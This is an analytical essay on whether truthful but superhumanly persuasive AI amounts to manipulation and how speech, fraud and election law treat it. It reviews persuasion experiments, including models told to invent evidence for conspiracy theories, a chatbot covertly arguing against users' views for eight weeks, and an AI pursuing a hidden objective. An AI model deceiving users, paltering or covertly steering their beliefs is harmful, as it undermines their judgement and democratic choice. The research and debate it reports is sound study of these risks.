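# Superhumanly persuasive AI and the limits of speech, fraud and election law

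## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Large language models, the AI systems that produce text, can hold conversations aimed at changing what people believe or do. Campaigners, advertisers and governments have long pursued the same aim through human speakers, and the law developed around those speakers. It forbids some of their methods, such as lying to get money or threatening voters, and mostly permits the rest. Experiments in 2026 found that AI out-persuades expert humans in text conversation. This raises a question that seldom arose under the older law, which is whether someone may use a machine to change millions of minds if every statement it produces is true. Superhuman persuasion, the usual name for this ability, means persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders under comparable conditions, though people can still resist it.

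### The four terms

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a belief or a choice by communication. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She points out that shoppers stay out later on long days, so working late would earn the team more commission. This is rational persuasion, because she offers reasons that her staff can weigh and reject. Some writers, including Susser and colleagues, use "persuasion" on its own to mean only this kind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, prefer the broad sense, because a person or a system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix good reasons with other methods. They add that there may be no clear boundary between the two when a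 speaker picks facts to support a case.

Coercion uses threats or force to change a choice by making refusal worse for the person. If the manager's argument fails and she threatens to fire anyone who goes home early, she is coercing her staff. The threat works only because they know about it.

Deception causes a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) imagines a homeowner who truthfully tells a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Lying is narrower than deception, because a liar has to state something he does not believe.

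Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, whether or not anyone says anything false. Suppose a couple are arguing, and one of them knows that the other still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before. Mentioning it in passing may wear the other down. Most people would feel that the guilty partner had been manipulated, although there was no lie or threat.

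Accurate fear appeals are borderline cases of manipulation. In one of Sunstein's examples, officials tell people that unless they do a certain thing, their chances of death from heart disease will triple. Suppose this is true because the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Many people who would be unconcerned by those figures will be alarmed by "triple". Sunstein considers choosing the alarming version at least mildly manipulative, because it looks like an effort to frighten. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom Sunstein quotes, sees no manipulation in making someone more afraid of a danger they have underestimated. The two judgements are compatible if the test is whether the fear fits the danger. "Triple" fails that test because it causes more alarm than two extra deaths in 100,000 deserve, while an official who gave both figures would probably pass.

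### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define manipulation, and the definition determines whether an open, truthful and overwhelmingly effective argument can count as manipulation.

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden influence, which typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. In one of their examples, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but ought not to drink. In another, friends who know that this person worries about gaining weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The articles work, and the person stays sober, which is what he or she wanted on reflection. On this account, only the second group manipulates, because its influence is hidden, even though the articles are true and the friends mean well. If they had been open about what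 they were doing, they would not have manipulated anyone, since a person who knows that others are trying to sway a decision can take that into account. By the same definition, an AI that identifies itself and its sponsor and then argues truthfully does not manipulate anybody, however many minds it changes.

In earlier work, Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people make reliable assumptions about why a message is there and roughly how it works, and a smoker can guess both. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, those assumptions would be wrong and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

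That answer is less secure when the persuader is superhuman. Someone who agrees to chat with a campaign's AI probably expects something like a well-read canvasser. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that the mild tricks people play on one another do limited damage because we have learned to expect them and because humans have roughly equal powers of intellect and communication. Both conditions may fail with a future AI system. A voter could therefore know who was speaking and why, and still badly misjudge how persuasive it could be. Susser and colleagues require that the hiding be intentional, so on their account the campaign probably still isn't manipulating her, unless it knows of her misjudgement and relies on it.

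Critics of the hidden-influence account mostly object that it leaves too much out. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips happen in plain view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, and people commonly call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that anyone who gives in to open pressure has been either coerced or moved by bad reasons. This reply keeps the theory simple but departs somewhat from ordinary usage.

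On a second family of accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. T. M. Wilkinson, whom Sunstein quotes, calls it influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". Taken literally, this definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, but not guilt trips. If it is broadened to any influence that is not rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. Neither reading covers arguments, because people use reason to understand and weigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps pressing rational arguments on a person who has every right to decide alone and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. The arguer is trying to influence the other person too much, but does not seem to be manipulating them.

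Sunstein's own account is harder to apply. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. His 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that does not respect that capacity, and he concedes that this is a bit too broad and still does not catch every case. He says that any definition that included reasoned persuasion would be wrong. But he also borrows from psychology the distinction between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and says that manipulators succeed by targeting the first or overwhelming the second. A speaker who tries to get the choice he wants by making a matter too complicated for listeners to follow is manipulating them, even if he tricks nobody.

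This matters for AI because its advantage in the 2026 experiments came mainly from supplying more information faster. An AI might make forty true, relevant claims in ten minutes, faster than anyone could check them. A reader who keeps up has been given an unusually good argument. Another reader might stop following after the tenth claim and conclude that a side with so much to say must be right, and it is doubtful that her powers of deliberation were "sufficiently" engaged. Susser and colleagues object to that word because how much engagement is enough is a question of values, which a definition of manipulation cannot settle by itself.

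Two further accounts depend on facts that the listener cannot see. According to Michael Klenk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view, a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons. A sponsor who tunes an AI only to change opinions, and would have accepted nonsense if it had worked, seems to fit this description even when the output is true. Tarsney looks only at effects. He proposes a stricter standard for AI than people apply to one another, under which a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. He wants these to be conditions that could actually be created, or nearly so, which makes the standard testable. Researchers could take a sample of voters whom an AI had won over, give them the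 opposing side's best case and two weeks to consider it, and count how many still endorsed their new choice. If most returned to their earlier choice, the AI would have manipulated them, even if everything it said was true. Even a large swing would not count as manipulation if most voters still endorsed their new choice.

None of these accounts treats persuasion as wrong merely because it is effective. Each requires a further element, which may be concealment, bypassing reason, overload, indifference to reasons, or a choice the person would not stand by after reflection.

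### Lawful by default

A practice is lawful by default when no rule forbids it, and nobody has to prove it harmless or approve it in advance. Coercion and deception have long been exceptions. Criminal law and tort law (which covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) restrict the use of force, Anglo-American courts have long treated deceit as a tort, and the US Federal Trade Commission polices "unfair and deceptive" trade practices. Perjury and lies to government officials are also punishable, and an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute cites them in arguing that American free-speech law has long tolerated rules against certain kinds of false speech.

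The law mostly leaves manipulation unregulated. Sunstein argues that this is because manipulation is everywhere, in advertising, political campaigns, friendships and family life, and often does little or no harm, so the costs of policing it would generally far exceed the benefits. It would also be exceptionally hard to regulate in a society committed to free markets and free expression. Exceptions include undue influence, where a person abuses a relationship or applies pressure that the law treats as overriding free choice, and the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI techniques. Otherwise, the lack of regulation reflects a judgement about what one human being can do to another with mild tricks, and Tarsney's doubt about roughly equal powers applies to that judgement too.

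In the United States the default is also hard to change, because the First Amendment limits what legislatures may do about speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, because it requires only an important interest and a restriction that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts apply it, for instance, to rules about the time and place of demonstrations that apply regardless of message. Commercial speech, which proposes a commercial transaction, gets a form of intermediate scrutiny, but only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. A government may ban a misleading advertisement outright. Courts have become more protective of advertisers over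 the decades, and *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) criticises them for extending to commercial speech the protection that ordinarily went only to core political and religious speech.

### The test case

In the weeks before a national referendum, a campaign group offers five million adults a text conversation with an AI. Each conversation opens with a notice that the voter is talking to an AI and that names the sponsor. Every claim the AI makes is true, and it does not select or arrange its claims to mislead. Anyone may decline or stop at any time. The conversations shift opinion far more than any human canvasser could.

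The size of that effect is stipulated to isolate the power to persuade from falsehood, secrecy and threats. A referendum is a good setting because the stakes are political. *Manipulation in Politics*, a survey of the philosophical literature, says that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. The group is plainly persuading people without coercing or deceiving them, but whether it is also manipulating them depends on which of the accounts above one accepts.

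Five variants each change one feature of the case.

- (a) True claims chosen to mislead. The AI still asserts nothing false, but it palters. Tarsney's example is a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's.

- (b) A hidden sponsor. The AI no longer discloses who is paying for the conversation. There is some evidence that disclosure matters. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw on-screen notices exposing its tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than participants who saw none. The notices covered tactics as well as motives, so a sponsor's name alone might do less.

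- (c) A product instead of a referendum. The same system, just as truthful and just as effective, sells a credit card. Susser and colleagues suspect that people will put up with more outside influence on their shopping than on their votes. American courts lean the other way, in that they allow the state more room to regulate advertising than political argument.

- (d) A government as sponsor. A ministry pays for the conversations and argues for the result that it prefers. Sunstein thinks it is in some respects especially bad to be the puppet of a government.

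- (e) The developer's own view. There is no campaign group. The company that makes a widely used AI assistant builds its view of the referendum into the default answers, so that people who ask an ordinary question receive an answer that leans one way. Smith and colleagues warn that models can steer users through incentives introduced in training or system design, and that users may experience the result simply as helpful advice. Tarsney compares the trust that drivers place in navigation apps, which could easily send them past particular billboards or restaurants.

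## How persuasive AI is, and how much depends on falsehood

The test case assumes an AI that persuades far better than any human canvasser while making only true claims. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. Some have compared AI with skilled human persuaders without requiring it to be accurate, while others have required accuracy but included no human experts.

### AI against expert humans

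*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, their partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral. A persuader's effect is how much more participants' agreement rose than the control group's.

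These effects are changes in agreement on a 0–100 scale, not changes in votes. A 13-point increase from 45 to 58 may change which side a person is on, but someone who moves from 20 to 33 would presumably still vote no.

The AI competed against strong human persuaders as well as ordinary members of an online survey panel. The strong persuaders included the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and world championship debaters, who chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. For the second experiment, the debaters could use a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

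AI was more persuasive than every group. In the first two experiments, it moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and by 4.1 points after they were coached. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI.

The fourth experiment tested fundraising. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. AI's advantage over the canvassers therefore extends to behaviour, although such a gift is a much smaller decision than most that campaigners care about.

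Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

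The superhuman persuasion that researchers have measured is an average advantage of a few points over very good human persuaders, in typed conversations between strangers in paid studies. The advantage might be smaller elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians or salespeople could do better than the people they tested, and so could a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. The study's software also prevented human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down. People may also be more persuasive in person, though recent studies of political messages found that video added little to text.

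### Why AI won

The second experiment also included a "constrained AI", which the researchers held to roughly the message length and reply speed of a debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

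The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when it was held to human speed, probably because speed lets an AI fit more into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, a measure called claim density, while the constrained AI made about 12. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect a difference between human and AI persuaders.

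Earlier and larger experiments had found the same link. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about hundreds of political issues. Each additional claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

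Another possible explanation is that AI sounds more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; experiment described below) found that words such as "completely" and "totally" partly accounted for an AI's lead over human persuaders. But in the 2026 contests, AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won.

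The case for claim density is good but incomplete. Constraining the AI changed the length, speed and number of claims of its messages at the same time, and 13 group averages are a small sample. The experiments also don't show why more claims should persuade. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. The explanation affects whether the AI in the test case is manipulating voters, because listeners respond to reasons in the first two, while the third is close to the overload that Sunstein regards as manipulative.

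### Does AI need falsehoods?

The AI systems in these contests could make false claims, and in the 2025 experiments the most persuasive ones made many. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but it also made the strongest persuaders less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

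Even so, the false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much less persuasive an AI would be if it made no false claims. If it dropped the false 30% of its 22 claims, it would make six or seven fewer. At 0.3 points per claim, its effect would fall by about 2 points from about 16, and by less if it could find true claims to replace the false ones. The estimate holds only if claims cause persuasion, which the experiments suggest but do not prove.

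Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the role of accuracy more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 if it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 if it argued against it. When they repeated the experiment with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the model raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The small difference between 12.9 and 11.0 could easily be chance.

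The accuracy instruction weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, which was 64% of its earlier effect.

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which fraud law and advertising law each cover with their own rules. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims to imply something false. Outright falsehoods may explain some of the effect, since about 6% of the model's claims were still false. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations.

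The results for arguing against conspiracy theories are probably the better guide to the test case. At least nine in ten of the theories were false, so an instruction to be accurate mostly handicapped the side promoting them. When the facts supported the AI's conclusion, being accurate made it only slightly less persuasive. Referendum questions are seldom simply true or false, and each side usually has plenty of true facts to choose from, so a truthful campaign would probably keep most of its persuasive power. It would also have a reason to mislead with true statements wherever the facts were against it, which is why the test case rules that out and variant (a) allows it.

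Liu and colleagues compared how well AI and people persuade, both truthfully and deceptively. Participants took a quiz for money while a partner tried to talk them into the right answer or the wrong one. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or a person who earned more by succeeding. When the partner argued for the right answer, participants went along with the AI 88.6% of the time and with the human 85.1%. For wrong answers, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. The AI beat motivated humans in both cases, but by a much smaller margin when it argued for the right answer.

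The margin was small partly because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right, which left truthful persuaders little room to outdo each other. It is less clear whether a truthful AI would lead by more on a contested political question. The human persuaders were also ordinary online participants, not experts. In a follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3, the truthful AI had no detectable advantage over human persuaders.

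### Whether listeners can tell

There is little sign that people recognise false claims well enough for a dishonest AI to lose influence and an honest one to gain it. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

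People are better at telling reliable AI advisers from unreliable ones when they learn the correct answers afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss a series of science and reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, rates that were statistically indistinguishable.

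Voters in a referendum campaign rarely get such feedback, and they learn the consequences years later, if at all. A voter could not easily tell the truthful AI in the test case from one that invents a third of its evidence, so an AI's accuracy would depend mainly on whoever built and deployed it. Developers' models differ widely in accuracy. When Costello and colleagues told four advanced models to promote conspiracy theories and let them invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and made few false claims. The other three usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false.

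### Open and covert persuasion

In the largest test comparing open and covert AI persuasion, open persuasion was more effective, mainly because covert persuasion had so few chances to work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

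The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument did. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. On that question, the open conversation moved 21 people in every 100 to the AI's side, while the covert campaign moved about one, too few to distinguish from zero.

Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot had fewer opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically gave it 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of open persuasion immediately, which favoured it.

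These results are somewhat reassuring about variant (e), in which a developer builds its own view into an assistant's default answers. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a developer that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade. The company would also reach far more than a few thousand people, and even a one-point shift could matter in a close vote.

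The test case is about open persuasion, where the evidence is less comforting. People in the open conversation were far more likely than others to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. Knowing that the speaker is a machine also seems to make little difference. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had the same AI argue for an immigration policy while calling itself either a human or an AI, and found it equally persuasive both ways.

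Telling people what the AI is trying to do may help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings gave people some protection. One warning explained that models can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and a more specific version stated which side this particular AI had been told to argue for. Many voters could infer the AI's side from the notice in the test case, because it names the sponsor. The notice might therefore make the AI somewhat less persuasive, but it is unlikely to remove the effect.

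### From one conversation to an electorate

Nobody has observed AI persuade a whole population overwhelmingly while telling the truth. Extrapolating from the experiments to that outcome means assuming that a large effect in a single conversation would remain large if the AI made only accurate claims, would occur across millions of people, and would last until they voted.

In the test case, the campaign offers a conversation to five million adults. The number of supporters it gains equals the number who accept, multiplied by the effect of a conversation and by the share of that effect that lasts.

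Suppose that every 100 conversations produce 21 extra supporters, as in the open conversation about basic income, and that 40% of them remain after a month. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinion remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline, from about 13 extra supporters per 100 conversations to about 5 after five weeks.

Reach is the least certain figure. Chen and colleagues ran a social media advertisement that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The other two rates in the table are hypothetical.

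| Share who accept | Conversations | Extra supporters at once | Extra supporters after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 44,000 | 9,300 | 3,700 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 105,000 | 42,000 |
| 50% | 2,500,000 | 525,000 | 210,000 |

At the advertisement's rate, the campaign gains fewer than one supporter for every thousand people it approaches. If half of them talk to the AI, it gains about 40 per thousand, which could decide a close referendum. Truthfulness matters much less in this calculation. If being truthful reduced the effect by 15%, the drop that Costello and colleagues saw when their model argued against conspiracy theories, the campaign would gain about 179,000 supporters instead of 210,000.

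The assumed effect is probably too large for a heated referendum. Many Americans have no firm view on basic income, and opinions about well-known politicians move less. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved her supporters a little over two points. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

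The fading of persuasive effects over time protects voters less than the ten-month figures suggest, because a campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day and can schedule its conversations for the final week.

Attention is the hardest limit to overcome. People in the experiments had agreed to take part in paid studies, and conversations in the 2026 policy contests lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people start such conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

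In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising, but they doubted that it could reach enough people. The chatbots they tested were only about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models outperformed the advertisements. That should lower the cost per vote, but it does not make people more likely to start a conversation with a chatbot.

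A campaign's AI also has to reach voters through websites and messaging services that other companies control, and those companies can demand proof of identity or block automated accounts. A developer whose assistant people already use every day does not face this barrier, but it still has to get them talking about the referendum.

Rival persuaders can also reduce some of an AI's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages suggesting ChatGPT was biased against a person's party made it less persuasive, though it still changed minds. The model was instructed to remain truthful, so opponents could use the same tactic against an honest AI. Corrections can also be powerful. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had before the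 first conversation. A truthful campaign would give its opponents fewer errors to correct, and they would have to answer it with arguments of their own.

In a referendum, both sides could use the same kind of AI, and a voter who talked to both systems would hear a strong case for each side. That balance disappears if only one side can afford the best system, or if the company that builds it lets it argue for only one side.

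## Why free-speech theory protects effective persuasion

The campaign in the test case does not lie, threaten voters or hide its sponsor, so a legislature that wanted to stop it could object only that the AI changes too many minds. For more than 150 years, leading defenders of free speech have denied that changing too many minds is a reason to restrict a speaker. They had human speakers in mind, so each step of their argument needs to be checked for a machine that argues better than people do.

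### From Mill to Strauss

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong about it. He considered the objection that governments already raise taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, so they should also be able to suppress opinions that they sincerely believe to be harmful. Mill replied that acting on an opinion is very different from preventing anyone from refuting it, because we are entitled to rely on our beliefs only if other people are free to contradict them. Banning an opinion as harmful instead of false raises the same problem, since people can also dispute whether it is harmful.

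Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging a question that is not self-evident. He thought humanity does as well as it does because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, as long as the means of correction remain available. His defence of free speech excluded speech that directly provokes harm. A newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

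US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote the best-known legal statement of the idea in 1927. As the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* recounts, Anita Whitney had attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party, and California convicted her under a law against joining groups that advocated crime and sabotage. In a separate opinion, Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods and fallacies through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence", and that only an emergency could justify repression. First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks* reprints a passage in which he added that, even in an emergency, the feared harm must be relatively serious.

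In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon shifted attention from the speaker to the listener. His "Millian principle" rules out two harms as reasons for restricting speech: that listeners come to hold false beliefs, and that they do something harmful because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. The principle limits the reasons a state may give for its laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* distinguishes it from a right to speak. Police may move a march because it blocks traffic, but not because onlookers might come to agree with the marchers.

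Scanlon's theory does not protect speech that supplies the means of doing harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”*, a teaching handout, applies this limit to a bank robbery. Arguing that a particular bank deserves to lose its money gives the robber a reason, while telling him the combination to the safe gives him a means. A tip about the bank's lax security could count as a reason or a means.

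Scanlon based the principle on a theory of legitimate government. In this theory, a state has only the powers that citizens could grant it while still regarding themselves as autonomous, which he took to mean having the final say over what they believe and how they weigh reasons. Citizens who let the state protect them from persuasive but false ideas would give up that say.

By 1978 Scanlon was asking why society should bear "unlimited costs" just because they arise in these two ways. He also saw that his principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, as Godfrey-Smith (2026) reports in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) called his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". He still accepts the principle for political speech, but for two more modest reasons. People have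 an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government that could restrict speech to save them from false beliefs would clearly threaten that interest. Laws against false advertising may be acceptable because they don't threaten this interest and may even serve it.

American lawyers use the legal scholar David Strauss's term, the "persuasion principle," for a rule against censoring speech merely because listeners might find it convincing. In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, Strauss (1991) argued that this principle underlies much of the Supreme Court's free-speech law. The Court does not state the rule itself, and Strauss inferred it from the decisions, as Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains. He wrote that the principle does not protect false statements of fact, because they deceive people instead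 of persuading them, or speech urging a crowd to break the law immediately, because it leaves the crowd no time to deliberate.

Strauss also appeals to autonomy, but he argues for it by comparing censorship to lying. A liar steers another person's decision by controlling what that person has to reason with. A government does much the same when it suppresses an argument to stop people from acting on it.

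### The argument

Put together, these writers offer an argument with three premises:

1. Adults are entitled to judge for themselves what to believe and how to vote.
2. The state is a poor judge of what people should believe, and it has its own interest in the answer.
3. Other people can answer a bad argument, given time.
4. So a speaker's success in persuading people is no reason to restrict the speech.

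Scanlon's 1972 theory rests almost entirely on the first premise, and his later view combines the first with the second. The third makes the conclusion easier to accept because it limits the damage that a persuasive but mistaken speaker can do. If the third premise is false, the conclusion may still be right, but protecting speech will allow more harm.

### Do listeners still judge for themselves?

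Opponents of AI regulation already rely on the first premise. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) quotes its lawyer Corbin Barthold, who objects that limits on AI output assume citizens "cannot be trusted to think for themselves".

That phrase could mean that citizens think well or that it is up to them to do the thinking. The experiments count against the first meaning, since listeners were poor at spotting false claims. But the premise needs only the second meaning, and Mill never claimed that most people judge well. A patient who accepts a specialist's advice after an explanation she could not have rebutted has still made the decision herself, and few people would say she lacked autonomy.

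The voter in the test case seems to be in a similar position. She can refuse the conversation, leave it, check the claims or ask a friend. Godfrey-Smith defends a version of Scanlon's 1972 view without its theory of legitimate government. He wants to protect speech that doesn't interfere with other people's choices, even if it is designed to be effective. His clear cases of interference are physical harm, threats and the use of legal or institutional power, none of which the campaign's AI uses.

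Unlike a good specialist, who recommends the treatment that seems best, the AI recommends whatever its sponsor wants. In the 2024 election experiment, chatbots moved each candidate's supporters towards the other candidate. If the same system could talk a voter into Yes or No, depending on who sponsored it, then being convinced by it gives her little evidence about which answer is right. Advocates have always been for hire, but juries hear one from each side, and most advocates are much less persuasive when the facts are against them.

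The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues found that AI also loses some persuasive force, at least on questions with a correct answer. A referendum question has no such answer, and much of the disagreement is about values, so voters probably have less protection there.

Schauer raises a more basic challenge in *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action*. Any free-speech principle has to protect speech more than it protects other conduct that does equal harm. People often justify this difference by saying that the listener's own decision comes between the speech and the harm, and Schauer questions whether that decision is enough to justify it. A superhuman persuader makes the question harder, because a campaign that knows roughly how many supporters its conversations will win can plan its gains much as it could if listeners made no decisions. But being able to predict how many people will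 be persuaded doesn't show that any one of them has lost control of the choice. Supermarkets can predict how much bread they will sell, and each customer still chooses whether to buy it.

Overload is a better reason to doubt that listeners are still judging. Scanlon's 1972 theory protects speech that moves people by pointing out what "they take to be good reasons" for acting. A voter who loses track of forty claims may take the length of the list to be a good reason, so Scanlon's wording seems to protect the AI even here, where Sunstein would see manipulation. Scanlon's later work handles the case better because he recognises that listeners have an interest in being well placed to decide, which includes some freedom from "noise", and that this can conflict with speakers' interest in being heard. Researchers could then test whether forty claims leave a voter better informed or overwhelmed.

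### Who else could be the judge?

Distrust of the state is the more practical premise. Even if some voters are overwhelmed, someone has to decide which persuasion is excessive, and that would most likely be an official. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* accepts distrust as a safeguard but argues that it needs limits, because unlimited distrust would count against every regulation of speech and leave elected officials unable to solve urgent problems. Following the political scientist Russell Hardin, the essay ties trust to past experience of whether people are motivated to look after our interests and competent to do it.

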